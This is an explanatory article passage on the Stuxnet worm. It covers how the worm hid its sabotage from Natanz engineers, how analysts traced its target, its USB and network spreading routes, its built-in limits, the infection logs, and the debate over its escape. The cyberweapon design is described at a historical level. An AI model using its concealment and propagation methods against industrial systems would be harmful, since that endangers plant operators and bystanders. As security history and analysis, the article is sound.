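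They also wanted to hit neighbouring cascades at the same time. While the controllers were counting, a part of the worm on a connected Windows computer monitored them. When one controller began its attack, this part set a marker in the others that let them skip the rest of their wait. Langner estimates that up to six cascades would have changed speed almost simultaneously. This required a Windows computer that stayed connected to the controllers, probably one running WinCC, Siemens's software for operators' screens. Langner found no WinCC screen in footage of the control rooms at Natanz, but notes that the plant may have had one elsewhere, for example on panels in the cascade hall.

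### How the code hid from engineers and operators

An engineer who suspected the controller would have connected a laptop to inspect the program running on it. If the laptop was infected, the replaced library file hid the attackers' changes. It left the parts they had added out of the list of the program's parts. When the engineer opened one of the plant's own parts that they had altered, the file removed the alterations before showing it. Loading a fresh copy of the program from that laptop would have reinfected the controller, because the file added the malicious code again during loading.

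All of this worked only on an infected computer. Symantec notes that an engineer using a clean one could recognise an infected controller by looking at the start of two standard parts of its program. But the people at Natanz would have needed a reason to try a different laptop, and that laptop must never have opened an infected project or been used with an infected USB stick.

During an attack, the code also kept the plant's program from reacting. One part of the program on these controllers runs every tenth of a second and can handle emergencies, but Stuxnet suspended it along with the rest. Symantec argues that if the plant's engineers had used this part for emergency shutdowns, operators who noticed a problem could not have used it to stop the machines safely. According to Albright and Stricker, the attack also disabled the control system's warnings and safety controls. They could not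 tell whether Natanz had other safety systems that would have prevented damage.

Analysts disagree about what operators saw on their screens. Symantec's dossier states that Stuxnet recorded the converters' normal frequencies and played them back to WinCC during the sabotage, using the library file functions it had intercepted. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He says it used recording and replay only in the pressure attack. The speed attack didn't need replay, he argues, because the control program was suspended and the screens kept showing the last speeds it had stored. A centrifuge normally runs at a constant speed, so an unchanging number would have looked right.

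Langner adds that the replay routine from the pressure attack would not have worked on the smaller S7-315. This doesn't quite refute Symantec's account, because his objection concerns a recording on the controller and Symantec places the playback on the Windows computer. But Langner's explanation is better supported. It requires only that the control program was suspended, which Symantec also found, whereas the dossier has only a few sentences on the playback and never describes the routine. His explanation also covers more cases, because frozen values in the controller would have appeared on any display that read them, while playback through the library file could show false values only on an infected computer.

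Either way, the concealment had gaps. Langner thinks that if anything had made experienced engineers suspect the rotor speeds, they would eventually have noticed, for instance with Siemens's own diagnostic tools, that their program stopped for up to an hour at a time. If 164 centrifuges really slowed from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a stop and sped up again, anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection would clearly have heard the change.

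### How analysts arrived at Natanz

When Langner first described the target checks in September 2010, he favoured a different place, the nuclear power station at Bushehr on Iran's southern coast. He labelled the idea ["completely speculative"](#)

 but had several reasons for it. Most infections were in Iran, Bushehr was running late, and a press photograph showed unlicensed Siemens software on a screen there. Russian contractors were also carrying laptops and USB sticks in and out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm mystery* set his theory beside that of Frank Rieger, a German security researcher who favoured Natanz. Rieger argued that the code seemed to repeat the same intrusion across many identical units, which suits a hall full of centrifuges better than a power station with many different controllers. Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, also saw nothing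 in the evidence that pointed to Bushehr.

Rieger was right about the layout, but no one outside the operation yet knew what the controllers were meant to control. Symantec could see that Stuxnet changed their programs and had asked the public for help. A Dutch specialist in Profibus replied, whom a note on *Stuxnet Lesson* identifies as its author, Hulsebos. With his tips, Symantec recognised the two numbers in the code as those of frequency converters. Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough*, from November 2010, explains that this left few possible targets. Few industrial processes need motors as fast as those Stuxnet targeted, and the United States controls the export of efficient converters above 600 hertz because they can be used in uranium enrichment.

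Albright and Stricker then compared the frequencies with what they knew of the IR-1. The maximum that Stuxnet commanded matched the limit of the IR-1's aluminium rotor, and the speed it restored after the slow-down matched the machine's nominal speed. A frequency of 1,410 hertz would probably have done less harm to Iran's next model, which had a carbon-fibre rotor. They still judged the evidence insufficient, because converters of this type also drive turbomolecular pumps, which many high-technology industries use to produce very high vacuums.

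The match at 1,064 hertz is stronger than it may look, because the official who gave Albright's institute that figure cannot have taken it from the worm. The official, from a government that followed Iran's programme closely, provided it in mid-2008, two years before anyone published any of Stuxnet's code. Another official, close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave 1,065 hertz.

As late as 9 December 2010, Kerr, Rollins and Theohary (2010) told the US Congress in *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* that "the actual target, if any, is unknown". In November, Langner accepted that the speed attack was aimed at centrifuges but thought the disabled code for the S7-417 was more likely meant for the steam turbine at Bushehr. That code looked like the work of different people with different tools.

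Langner changed his mind in late December, while rereading a report by Albright's institute. It mentioned that an IR-1 cascade has 164 centrifuges, and he remembered that the disabled code worked on a table of 164 by 6 entries. Six cascades make 984 centrifuges, close to the 1,000 or so that Iran had recently replaced. Langner bet in *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) that the broken machines had all been attached to one infected S7-417. The table did match the cascades, but his bet assumed that the disabled code had run.

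A few weeks later he found a closer match. Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, a former head of Iran's nuclear programme, had said on television in 2006 that the cascades had 15 stages, and scientists had used his remarks to work out the ideal number of centrifuges in each stage. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) compared their result with the grouping in the code. The code also had 15 stages, with 24 centrifuges in the largest, but in roughly the reverse order, as if numbered from the other end. Albright and colleagues concluded in February 2011 that the layout was identical to that of a cascade at Natanz. In an extract in Seenthis' *#stuxnet files*, they call this "perhaps the strongest evidence" that Natanz was the target.

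The best evidence came from code that the attackers no longer used. Langner and Symantec argued for a while over whether this code was disabled. Langner (2011) found it implausible that it was, partly because he had seen the worm search controllers for a data block that belonged to the code. McDonald and colleagues later recovered an older version in which the code worked, and by 2013 Langner also wrote that the later version no longer ran it. He thinks the attackers were careless to leave it in.

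The identification of Natanz rests on the two payloads together. The speed attack's checks would have accepted any plant with enough of the right converters running at the right speeds, including an enrichment plant with cascades of another size. Stuxnet 0.5, by contrast, had compared the labels of individual valves with the numbering at Natanz. Langner suggests that the looser check and wider copying might have led the attackers to secret Iranian sites they didn't know about. A large installation of vacuum pumps could in principle have met the speed attack's conditions, but Vacon searched for a customer whose equipment met them and found none, according to Environmental Protection's *Vacon* (2010).

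The configuration of the converters also suggests that the target was a cascade of 164 motors. One communications module could serve 31 converters, so five could serve only 155, and a cascade of that size would need six. The code allowed for six modules on one controller, although Siemens's documentation recommended no more than four. Langner counted this arrangement among the most striking evidence in the speed attack.

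By the end of 2010, Langner (2010) considered it "beyond reasonable doubt" that Stuxnet's purpose was to damage Iran's centrifuges. Symantec was slower to name the target. The industry blog Findings From the Field noted that Symantec had begun to mention centrifuges and cascades in the February 2011 edition of its dossier but still avoided the words "Natanz" and "uranium". McDonald and colleagues named Natanz in 2013.

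No one has publicly confirmed that Natanz used the converters that the code looked for. Iran never told the Agency what make of converter it used there, and it had bought converters from several countries, including Germany and Turkey. Albright and Stricker did not know whether Fararo Paya supplied the enrichment programme. Vacon stated that it had not sold converters to Iran "against the embargo", which does not rule out legal sales or smuggling. Langner wrote in 2011 that the code proves what the attackers intended, but not whether the infected controllers at Natanz were connected to Vacon converters. He added that it also does not prove whether the objects that inspectors' cameras recorded leaving the plant were broken centrifuges or "oversize soda cans".

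## How Stuxnet copied itself and what limited its copying

The 2007 version of Stuxnet could reach an unconnected engineering computer only inside an infected project file. From June 2009 the worm could also travel by USB stick and over office networks, between computers that had never run Siemens software.

Langner attributes the change to the attackers' lack of direct access to the right staff. Symantec's explanation starts from the last step, reaching an engineering computer, which only a USB stick could do. In its scenario, which it labels as speculation, the attackers infect a contractor or an insider, and the worm spreads from PC to PC through that organisation's network until it reaches one that shares sticks with an engineering computer. The attackers could hardly know in advance which PC that would be, so they needed copies on many PCs.

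This explains why the worm used both networks and USB sticks, but not why the attackers changed their method in 2009, since the earlier version had faced the same unconnected computers. Losing access would explain the timing, though Langner inferred that loss from the code alone. McDonald and colleagues have a simpler explanation. They take the more aggressive later versions as a sign that the first had not fully achieved what the attackers wanted. That would have given the attackers enough reason to try harder even if they still had an agent in place.

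### The routes from one computer to the next

McDonald and colleagues compared the routes in the four versions that researchers have recovered.

| Route | 2007 version | June 2009 version | March and April 2010 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7 project files | yes | yes | yes |
| USB sticks | only inside project files | through a Windows feature that starts programs automatically | through a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts |
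| Local networks | no | yes | yes |
| Updates between infected machines | yes | yes | yes |

When someone plugged a USB stick into an infected computer, the worm copied itself to the stick. The June 2009 version relied on Windows to start the copy when the stick was plugged into another computer. From March 2010, the worm used a zero-day flaw in Windows that let the copy start as soon as a user opened the stick's folder. Another malicious program had used the same flaw in November 2008, but analysts recognised it only when they examined Stuxnet, and Microsoft patched it in August 2010. The 2010 versions also hid their files on the stick, so the people using it were unlikely to notice anything.

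Stuxnet spread across local networks in several ways. It copied itself to other machines through shared folders, using the access rights of their users. It exploited a zero-day in the Windows print service, which a security magazine had described in April 2009 but Microsoft did not patch until September 2010. It also exploited an older flaw in Windows file sharing on machines whose owners had never installed a patch available since 2008. Finally, it could log in to WinCC's database servers with a fixed password that Siemens had built into the product.

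Like its predecessor, the worm infected Step 7 projects. It skipped the example projects that come with the software and any project that nobody had used in three and a half years. These rules limited it to files that an engineer might take to a plant.

Infected computers on the same network still updated each other, which infected no new machines. Symantec thinks the attackers wanted to reach computers without internet access through others on the network that had it. Project files could also carry updates across an air gap. If someone opened an infected project on a computer that had an older copy of the worm, the copy in the project replaced it.

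### The limits on copying

Every route required an existing link between two computers, such as a shared network, a USB stick or a project that two engineers both worked on. Langner stresses that the worm, unlike Slammer, never tried random addresses. This was probably the most important limit, because each copy could reach only the contacts of the people who used the infected computer. Symantec infers that the real target must have been close to the machines the attackers infected first. But a "local" network can include distant offices that a company links through encrypted connections over the internet, and the worm could reach a computer in one of those offices as easily as one in the next room.

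The worm also counted how many computers each USB stick had infected, and after three it deleted its files from the stick. Symantec traced one stick that infected exactly three computers, all at the same organisation on 11 May 2010. The last two were infected within 17 seconds of each other, by the computers' own clocks. This is consistent with the limit but doesn't prove that the limit worked, since the stick may not have been plugged into a fourth computer.

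An infected computer also copied the worm to USB sticks only during the first 21 days after its own infection. Symantec lists this limit only for sticks, not for the worm's other routes. Each newly infected computer started its own 21 days, so the rule didn't set an end date for the whole outbreak. More than 50 such periods would fit back to back between June 2009 and June 2012.

Raymond, Conti and colleagues (2013) describe both rules differently in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage*. They write that Stuxnet should have deleted itself after 21 days, that neither this control nor the limit of three worked, and that the error let the worm reach several countries. Symantec's analysis of the code mentions no such fault, and it describes the 21 days as the period for infecting sticks, not as a deadline for self-deletion. Symantec thinks the chains of infection it reconstructed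 seldom branch partly because of the limit of three, but more because few copies were recovered. Symantec's account is more detailed and safer to follow.

The best-known limit is the end date, 24 June 2012, three years and a day after the first infection that Symantec could trace. The worm checked the date before installing itself on a new computer and again before copying itself to a USB stick, and stopped if the date had passed. Liam O Murchu, who co-wrote Symantec's dossier, said in Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) that on computers that already had the worm, the code would keep running but would no longer copy itself to USB sticks. Schneier, by contrast, wrote in 2010 that the worm would also delete itself on that day.

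The date also did not protect a plant whose controllers already carried the sabotage code. Eric Byres, of the company Tofino Security, told TechNewsWorld that the worm was "more like neutered, rather than dead". He thought it had more or less stopped spreading long before the date, about a month after its discovery, because antivirus companies had quickly learned to detect it. Its predecessor, Stuxnet 0.5, stopped spreading in July 2009, but years later Symantec was still finding a small number of dormant copies in project files around the world.

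All such dates depend on the infected computer's clock. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack*, Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, points out that people with unlicensed software may set their clocks back years to keep a trial period from expiring. The end date might never arrive on their computers.

The worm stopped using the print-service flaw on 1 June 2011 but could still spread in other ways. It was also set to stop using the older file-sharing flaw in January 2030, too late to limit its spread in practice. A more important limit was that the worm used this older flaw only if the antivirus data it found dated from before 2009.

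Stuxnet quit before installing itself if one entry in the Windows settings held a particular eight-digit number. Symantec thinks the entry meant either "already infected" or "do not infect". If it meant "do not infect", the attackers could have used it to protect their own test machines. Nobody outside the operation knew about the entry until analysts published it, so nobody else could have used it for protection before then. The number can be read as 9 May 1979, the day Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent member of its Jewish community. Symantec warns against treating this as evidence of Israeli involvement, because the digits may be arbitrary and attackers have good reason to plant false clues.

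The worm also quit on 64-bit versions of Windows, which spared many newer computers. The reason seems to be compatibility more than restraint, since the worm installed drivers, and a driver written for 32-bit Windows doesn't work on a 64-bit system. The list of Windows versions that the worm accepted also includes Windows Server 2008 R2, which exists only in 64-bit form, so its developers probably weren't trying to spare 64-bit machines on principle.

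Finally, the worm contained a routine for uninstalling itself. According to Symantec, the routine cleared the Windows computer of the worm's drivers, main file and settings, and of the false library that stood between Step 7 and the controllers. Symantec mentions no date or count that would have triggered the routine, so it did not act as an automatic limit.

Several of the limits were settings stored alongside the program, so the attackers could change them without rewriting the code. These settings included the deadline for installation, the minimum free space on a USB stick, and whether the worm should infect sticks or clean them. In April 2010 the attackers postponed the end date for spreading by stick, though Symantec does not give the new date. McDonald and colleagues give 24 June 2012 as the stop date for all the 2009 and 2010 versions, so the change probably didn't allow any new infections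 after that date.

Stuxnet could infect any PC with a suitable version of Windows, whatever its country, language or owner, and whether or not it had Step 7. The attackers could easily have restricted it to fewer computers. Raymond and colleagues note that the first version of Conficker, a worm from 2008, did not infect computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting. Stuxnet already checked for Step 7 so that it could report the result to the command servers, but the result didn't affect whether it stayed on the computer.

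Stuxnet had no limit on the length of a chain of infections, although each copy carried a log of the computers it had passed through. The attackers could have made the worm check that log and stop after, say, five steps. Perhaps they didn't know how many steps lay between their first victims and the centrifuges.

### Three computers per stick, any number of sticks

The limit of three infections applied to each stick, not to each computer, so one infected computer could lead to many more. For example, if four colleagues plugged their sticks into a contractor's laptop that had caught the worm a week earlier, and each then used the stick on three other computers, the laptop would have caused 12 infections without any stick exceeding the limit.

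Let *d* be the average number of sticks that an infected computer infects and passes on, and *k* the average number of computers that each of those sticks goes on to infect. The limit means that *k* can't exceed three. For spread by stick alone, the reproduction number is then

R = d · k

Nobody has measured *d* or *k* for Stuxnet, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a stick infects 1.5 computers on average. In an office where half the infected computers pass on a stick, *d* is 0.5 and R is 0.75. A hundred infected machines infect 75 more, those infect about 56, and the outbreak dies out at about 400 machines in all. In another office, where each infected computer passes on two sticks, R is 3. If enough computers are within reach, a hundred machines infect 300, those infect 900, and after five rounds 36,400 machines have had the worm. Both offices have the same limit of three and the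 same average number of infections per stick.

The limit could guarantee an R below one only if fewer than one infected computer in three passed on a stick, which seems unlikely among engineers who exchange files by stick all day. The limit did prevent a single stick from causing a large outbreak. An instructor who carried an infected stick around a classroom of 30 computers would have infected three of them instead of 30. But none of the conditions Symantec lists would have kept a cleaned stick from picking up a new copy later at another infected computer, presumably with its count reset.

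The 21-day window reduced *d* instead. A laptop that infects one USB stick a week infects three before the window closes. Without the window, it would infect 52 in a year.

Local networks come on top of this. If each infected machine also infects *n* others directly over the network, then

R = d · k + n

In the first office, an *n* of only 0.5 raises R from 0.75 to 1.25, so an outbreak that would have died out grows instead, even though the limits on each stick still apply. It won't grow at that rate for long inside one building, because *n* falls towards zero once most of the suitable PCs on the network have a copy. The worm then needs a stick, a project file or a travelling laptop to reach another network.

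The worm's wide spread doesn't prove that its limits failed, though several commentators have assumed it does. Clarke said in early 2012 that Stuxnet had a built-in time to live and that "somehow it didn't work", because the worm had got loose, but the end date in the code was still three months away. An ABC News commentary (2011) also concluded that the controls had failed, and mentioned an instruction for the worm to shut itself down on a date in 2009. Stuxnet 0.5 did have a stop date in 2009, but it wasn't the version that had spread around the world.

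### Why the attackers limited the copying

Clarke explained these limits by telling Smithsonian Magazine that Stuxnet felt as if "a team of Washington lawyers" had written or governed it. He had sat through many meetings in which government lawyers reviewed proposals for covert action and wanted to limit the effects so that there would be no collateral damage. As evidence, he cited the worm's end date and the checks it made before attacking. The ABC News commentary likewise describes such controls as rare among hackers but common in the covert operations of certain countries. It suggests that the worm's designers took the controls less seriously than the attack itself.

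According to press reports cited in New Paradigms Forum's *Law and the Worm*, American planners decided against certain cyberattacks on Serbian and Iraqi networks in the 1990s and in 2003 because they feared that the code would spread. One general said they had worried about taking down "all the automated banking machines in Paris". Officials who remembered those decisions would have wanted to know what would stop a self-copying weapon from spreading too far.

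Clarke based his argument on the style of the code and his own experience, and did not claim to know of an actual review. His evidence also fits other motives. Strict target checks protect bystanders, but they also protect the operation from discovery, because wrecked motors at a German factory would have brought in investigators within days.

The end date doesn't settle the matter either, because two earlier worms that a lawyer is unlikely to have approved also had one. O Murchu told Defense One that such dates are "very unusual" in finished malware, and that malware writers sometimes put them in test versions so that these don't spread and attract attention. Raymond and colleagues, who surveyed malicious programs back to 1982, found more of them than his remark suggests. Welchia, a worm from 2003, was set to shut itself down on 1 January 2004, and the email worm MyDoom stopped spreading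 on 12 February 2004.

*The Day The Stuxnet Died*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, suggests a more practical explanation for the dates, which is that the attackers planned to update the worm by June 2011, when its print-service exploit expired, and to retire or replace it by June 2012. Stuxnet 0.5 supports this, since the attackers built its successor twelve days before its stop date. A legal requirement for every version to expire could have produced the same dates, but it would not explain why the new version was ready just before the old one expired.

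Secrecy best explains the limits on USB sticks. The fewer computers a stick infected, the less likely it was to reach someone who would investigate. Other parts of the code only make sense as measures against detection. Before installing itself, the worm checked which antivirus program was running and stopped if it could not get around it. Similarly, the condition on the file-sharing flaw avoided computers with up-to-date antivirus data. These two rules spared people with good protection, but they did not protect bystanders as a group, because the worm could still infect people without it.

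Secrecy can't have been the overriding aim, though. Langner argues that the attackers were much less worried about discovery by 2009, since a worm with so many zero-days was bound to interest any analyst. The log inside each copy was also a risk, because it could lead an analyst back to the first victims. He thinks the attackers foresaw that the worm would spread to uninvolved computers, accepted this, and wanted to monitor it. From the worm's reports to the command servers, they could learn which contractors worked at Natanz and who their other clients were. That gave them a reason to limit the copying only loosely.

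Concern for bystanders for their own sake has the least support. If the attackers had cared about bystanders, they would probably have made the worm leave computers without Step 7 after a while, or run its uninstall routine on the end date. They also left in the code that could change three bytes on a larger Siemens controller at an unrelated plant. A lawyer might have accepted weaker protections, since the law of armed conflict is chiefly about harm to civilians and their property, and a hidden file on an office PC does them very little harm. Strict rules for the payload and loose ones for copying are therefore compatible with a legal review, but they are also what one would expect from attackers who only wanted to avoid being caught before the centrifuges broke.

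The order in which the limits changed suggests that the attackers changed them for operational reasons. Each version from June 2009 to April 2010 could spread more easily, or for longer, than the one before it, as the attackers tried harder to reach their target. Lawyers may still have approved each change.

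## 2009 to 2012: from five organisations to 100,000 machines

The log inside each copy of Stuxnet is the best evidence of how the worm spread. Whenever the worm infected a computer, it logged the time, the computer's name and address, and the name of its Windows network, and the next copy carried the whole log with it. In September 2010, Symantec had too few copies to learn much from these logs. By February 2011 it had 3,280 different copies, some from other antivirus companies, and their logs recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these traced back to ten initial infections in five organisations with a presence in Iran.

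### What the logs can show

Suppose a contractor's laptop infects an office PC, which then infects two others. If an antivirus company recovers the copy from one of those two, the copy's log lists the laptop, the first PC and the PC where the copy was found. The company therefore learns of three infections from one copy, but the other PC is missing because the log records only the path that copy took. Symantec learned of between three and four infections for each copy it had.

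A chain of infections was likely to appear in the logs if it reached customers of a large antivirus company, but it left no trace if it died out on a computer nobody examined. Symantec also had few copies of the June 2009 version, probably partly because infected machines replaced old versions of the worm with newer ones, and this makes the early seedings look smaller than they were. The infection times come from the infected computers' own clocks, and Symantec warns that some may be wrong. The 12,000 infections are only about an eighth of those it knew of by other means. The logs are therefore good evidence of where the worm started and which way it spread, but weaker evidence of how many machines each branch infected.

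The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky identified the five organisations, which Symantec had not named. Kaspersky collected its own set of more than 2,000 copies of the worm and matched the network names in the logs to Iranian companies. The table combines Symantec's dates with the names in Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014).

| Version built | First infection | Organisation | Full days after the build |
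|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2009 | 23 June 2009 | Foolad Technic | 0 (12 hours) |
| 22 June 2009 | 28 June 2009 | Behpajooh | 6 |
| 22 June 2009 | 7 July 2009 | Neda | 14 |
| 22 June 2009 | 19 July 2009 (7 July according to Kaspersky) | Control-Gostar Jahed | 26 |
| 1 March 2010 | 23 March 2010 | Behpajooh | 22 |
| 14 April 2010 | 26 April 2010 | Foolad Technic | 11 |
| 14 April 2010 | 11 May 2010 (three computers) | probably Kalaye Electric | 26 to 27 |
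| 14 April 2010 | 13 May 2010 | Behpajooh | 28 |

The first four companies all worked in industrial automation. Foolad Technic, for example, designed control systems for Iranian steelworks and power plants. The fifth company's identity is less certain, because the logs contain only the word "Kala", which could also refer to Kala Naft. Kaspersky favours Kalaye Electric, where Iran had developed and tested the IR-1 centrifuge, and is surprised that the attackers had not released the worm there in 2009.

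The list is strong evidence that the attackers planted the worm at these companies deliberately, because five companies chosen by chance would be very unlikely to include so many that programmed controllers. The attackers also infected the same computer at Foolad Technic again after ten months, and they used all three versions of the worm at Behpajooh. Kaspersky thinks they may have wanted the companies' files as well as a way into Natanz, since the worm collected information about the Step 7 projects it found.

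It is less clear how the first copies arrived. Kaspersky argues that twelve hours was too short for a USB stick to travel from the developers to Foolad Technic. But someone in Iran could have received the file over the internet and copied it to a stick there, and a clock set to another time zone could change the interval by several hours. At the fifth company, the worm appeared on three computers in one day, and the names of at least two suggest they were servers. Kaspersky considers this practically incompatible with an infected email, and Symantec's finding that a single stick infected all three supports that view.

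### Why the March 2010 seeding spread furthest

According to Symantec, the March 2010 version caused 69 per cent of the recorded infections, or about 8,300. The attackers had seeded that version only once, at Behpajooh.

The March 2010 version could spread more easily than the June 2009 version because it used a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts. But the April version was almost identical, and the attackers seeded it at three companies, including Behpajooh. Better code therefore can't fully explain why the March version caused a larger outbreak. The March version also had a head start of almost five weeks. If infections had doubled every three weeks, a rate chosen only for illustration, the head start alone would have made its outbreak about three times as large as one that began in late April.

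Symantec offered two other explanations. The attackers may have infected a computer in a department with weaker security, or the recovered copies may give a false picture. Kaspersky found a more specific reason in the logs. On 24 April 2010, the worm passed from Behpajooh's network to one called MSCCO, which most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had many computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. Within two or three months, this branch of the infection had reached thousands of machines, and by July it had spread to companies in Russia and Belarus.

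In the logs that Kaspersky examined, the infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed never left those companies. Even at Behpajooh, the worm hardly spread after the seedings of June 2009 and May 2010. A single reproduction number for Stuxnet would hide these differences, because its spread depended heavily on whether an infected machine ever connected to a large network. The attackers chose Behpajooh, but they could hardly have controlled where its staff went next. Kaspersky suspects that the first infected computer was a laptop that joined the company's network only occasionally, because its network address changed on 29 March.

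The figure of 69 per cent may still be too high, because antivirus companies had more chances to recover a copy from a branch that reached several countries than from one that stayed inside an office in Tehran.

### The count of September 2010

On 20 July 2010, Symantec began its larger count, based on the worm's reports to its command servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, at more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 per cent of the machines were in Iran. An organisation's computers often share one address, so the number of affected households and organisations was probably well below 100,000.

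Iran's true share was probably higher. On 22 August, Symantec stopped seeing new infections from Iran, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers and not because the worm had stopped spreading there.

Iran's large share of infections helped persuade many people that Iran was the target, but David Harley of ESET warned against that inference in SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Sux or Stuxnet Success Story?*. He argued that infection statistics show how the worm spread, not what its payload was designed to find. Germany had few infections overall but a large share of the affected industrial plants that Siemens knew of. Infection counts also depended on how well people patched their computers and which antivirus software they used. The logs later supplied better evidence that Iran was the target, since all ten infection chains began at organisations active there. Harley was right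 that most infections were collateral even in Iran, where about 60,000 machines had reported to the servers, far more than could have been steps on the way to one plant's controllers.

### How VirusBlokAda found the worm

VirusBlokAda discovered the worm because it was crashing computers. Sergey Ulasen, who led the company's investigation, described the discovery to Kaspersky (2011) in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*. A customer in Iran had complained that Windows kept failing and restarting. Ulasen first suspected a conflict between programs, but then heard that other computers on the customer's network had the same problem, including some with newly installed Windows. He discussed the problem by phone with a colleague near Tehran, then gained remote access to an infected machine. After much effort, his team found the hidden files.

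The worm's drivers carried a valid digital signature from Realtek, a maker of computer chips. Windows uses such signatures to check that a file comes from a known company, so Ulasen's team concluded that someone had stolen Realtek's signing certificate. VirusBlokAda tried to alert Microsoft and Realtek but got no proper response. It then published what it knew on its website and a security forum. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the story, and the researcher Frank Boldewin noticed that the worm looked for Siemens software.

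An engineer calling himself Behrooz had already come close to finding the worm. Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014), an extract from Kim Zetter's book, describes how he reported on an online forum that every PC at his company had the same error in a Step 7 library file. He had noticed that the error spread when files were moved by USB stick but not by disc, and he suspected a virus. His colleagues' antivirus scans found nothing, and there is no sign that anyone on the forum solved the problem.

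Symantec dates VirusBlokAda's report to 17 June 2010. Microsoft issued a warning on 16 July, after the head of a German antivirus testing lab had put Ulasen in touch with Microsoft's security team. The issuer of Realtek's certificate revoked it the same day. On 17 July, ESET found a new driver signed with a certificate belonging to another chip maker, JMicron. The issuer revoked that certificate on 22 July, and Siemens released a removal tool that day. Microsoft patched the shortcut flaw on 2 August, 46 days after the first report, though antivirus programs could detect the worm by then.

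Whether the worm's loose copying led to its discovery depends on who VirusBlokAda's customer was. Harley thought it did, arguing that the better a program copies itself, the sooner someone notices it. Larry Constantine, a software designer who had worked on Siemens's programming tools for controllers, replied that the worm's worldwide spread did not lead to its discovery, because VirusBlokAda found it on computers in Iran. The computers were in Iran, but Ulasen's Iranian contact asked never to be named, and the customer may have been a bystander whom the worm reached only because it copied itself so freely inside the country.

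### Did the worm escape from Natanz?

In a 2012 New York Times article, Sanger reported that the worm had started inside the plant and got out by mistake. D'Ascanio (2015) reprints much of the article in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. According to the participants Sanger interviewed, the attackers had sent a new variant into Natanz shortly before the summer of 2010. An error in the worm's code let it spread to an engineer's computer when he connected the computer to the centrifuges. When he left the plant and went online, the worm did not detect the change in its surroundings and began to copy itself around the world. One official told President Obama, "We think there was a modification done by the Israelis".

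Sanger told WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that he and his colleagues had first assumed intelligence officials released the worm on the internet to get it into the plant. "In fact, we had it backward," he said.

Langner considers the escape from the controller technically impossible. An infected controller held only the payload, not the code that infects Windows, so a laptop could not catch the worm from it. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes at length an interview in which Constantine made the same objection and added that the worm had no means of spreading across the open internet. Constantine went too far in saying that the worm had never been widespread, and he later acknowledged that he might have some details wrong. But the objection about the controller doesn't depend on those details, and Langner reached it from his own analysis of the code.

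The supposed error is also hard to find in the code. A mistake in detecting the worm's surroundings could have started the copying only if a rule had otherwise confined copying to Natanz. The recovered versions of 2009 and 2010 had target checks for the payload but no such rule for spreading. Schneier had wondered in October 2010 why the worm didn't erase itself when it detected that it was in the wrong network.

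The logs are also evidence against Sanger's account. None of the first infections was at Natanz. This alone doesn't rule out an escape from the plant, because a copy could have entered from a contractor and left again, and its log would still begin with the contractor. But the branch that caused most of the recorded infections went from Behpajooh to Mobarakeh Steel in April 2010 without passing through Natanz, and it was already spreading before the summer in which officials said the worm had escaped.

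Langner's alternative explanation doesn't depend on an error. Contractors who worked at Natanz took their infected laptops to other clients. At a client's site, perhaps a cement plant, the worm could infect the laptops of other contractors, who carried it further. Eventually, it reached another continent through an encrypted link between distant offices. Symantec also attributes the spread to organisations that worked together. It found 1,800 different network names among the 12,000 infections.

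Part of Sanger's story could still be true. An engineer's laptop might have picked up the worm from another Windows computer at Natanz, or from a USB stick, and carried it out of the plant. The "modification" might have been the shortcut exploit that the attackers added in March 2010, which did help the worm spread but was deliberate. Both are guesses. When the article appeared, Langner suspected that one of Sanger's sources wanted to blame somebody else for a side effect the attackers had not anticipated. By 2013 he had concluded that they had anticipated it.

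### Could the attackers have called it off?

According to the International Business Times, which quotes Sanger's article, Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They told him it was unclear how much the Iranians knew about the code, and showed him evidence that it was still causing havoc. He decided to continue, and in the following weeks the attackers sent two newer versions into Natanz.

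The recovered code doesn't confirm that last part. The latest version researchers have found dates from April 2010, two months before the discovery. Symantec thinks a fourth version probably existed, but nobody has recovered a copy.

Obama could have stopped further seedings but, Langner argues, could not have ended the attack, because the attackers had no way to remove the payload from an infected controller. The worm had no instruction to do so, even on computers that could still reach the command servers, and its uninstall routine cleaned only the Windows computer. Someone at the plant would have had to reload every controller from a clean computer, which the attackers could have arranged only by what Langner calls "a friendly phone call to Natanz or Tehran". The engineers could have identified a clean computer without antivirus software, by searching for one file name.

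Through the command servers, the attackers could send new code to any infected machine that was online, including the collateral infections, and they could presumably have told it to run the uninstall routine. All 100,000 machines in Symantec's count were able to contact those servers at some point, but Symantec mentions no attempt to clean them up. A sudden mass removal would have left the attackers unable to see where the worm had gone, and might have drawn attention to it while it was still secret.

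In August 2010, Iran's national telecommunications company blocked the connections to the servers, so the attackers could no longer monitor or update the infected computers in Iran over the internet. The worm now ran on its own, though the attackers could still have brought in a new version on a USB stick. Symantec thinks the first attack was probably over by the time VirusBlokAda found the worm, so a recall order that summer would have come late anyway.

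### What the collateral infections cost

There is no confirmed case of Stuxnet damaging machinery outside Natanz. The 15 infected plants that Siemens knew of included chemical plants, power stations and factories, according to The Local's *Cyber worm found at German industrial plants*. Ten of the companies affected were based outside Germany, in the United States, Asia and elsewhere in Western Europe. A later presentation by Siemens (2021) lists 24 infected PCs with its automation software, more than 10,000 other infected PCs and no damaged plants. It cites a German newspaper article from September 2010, so the figures were eleven years old.

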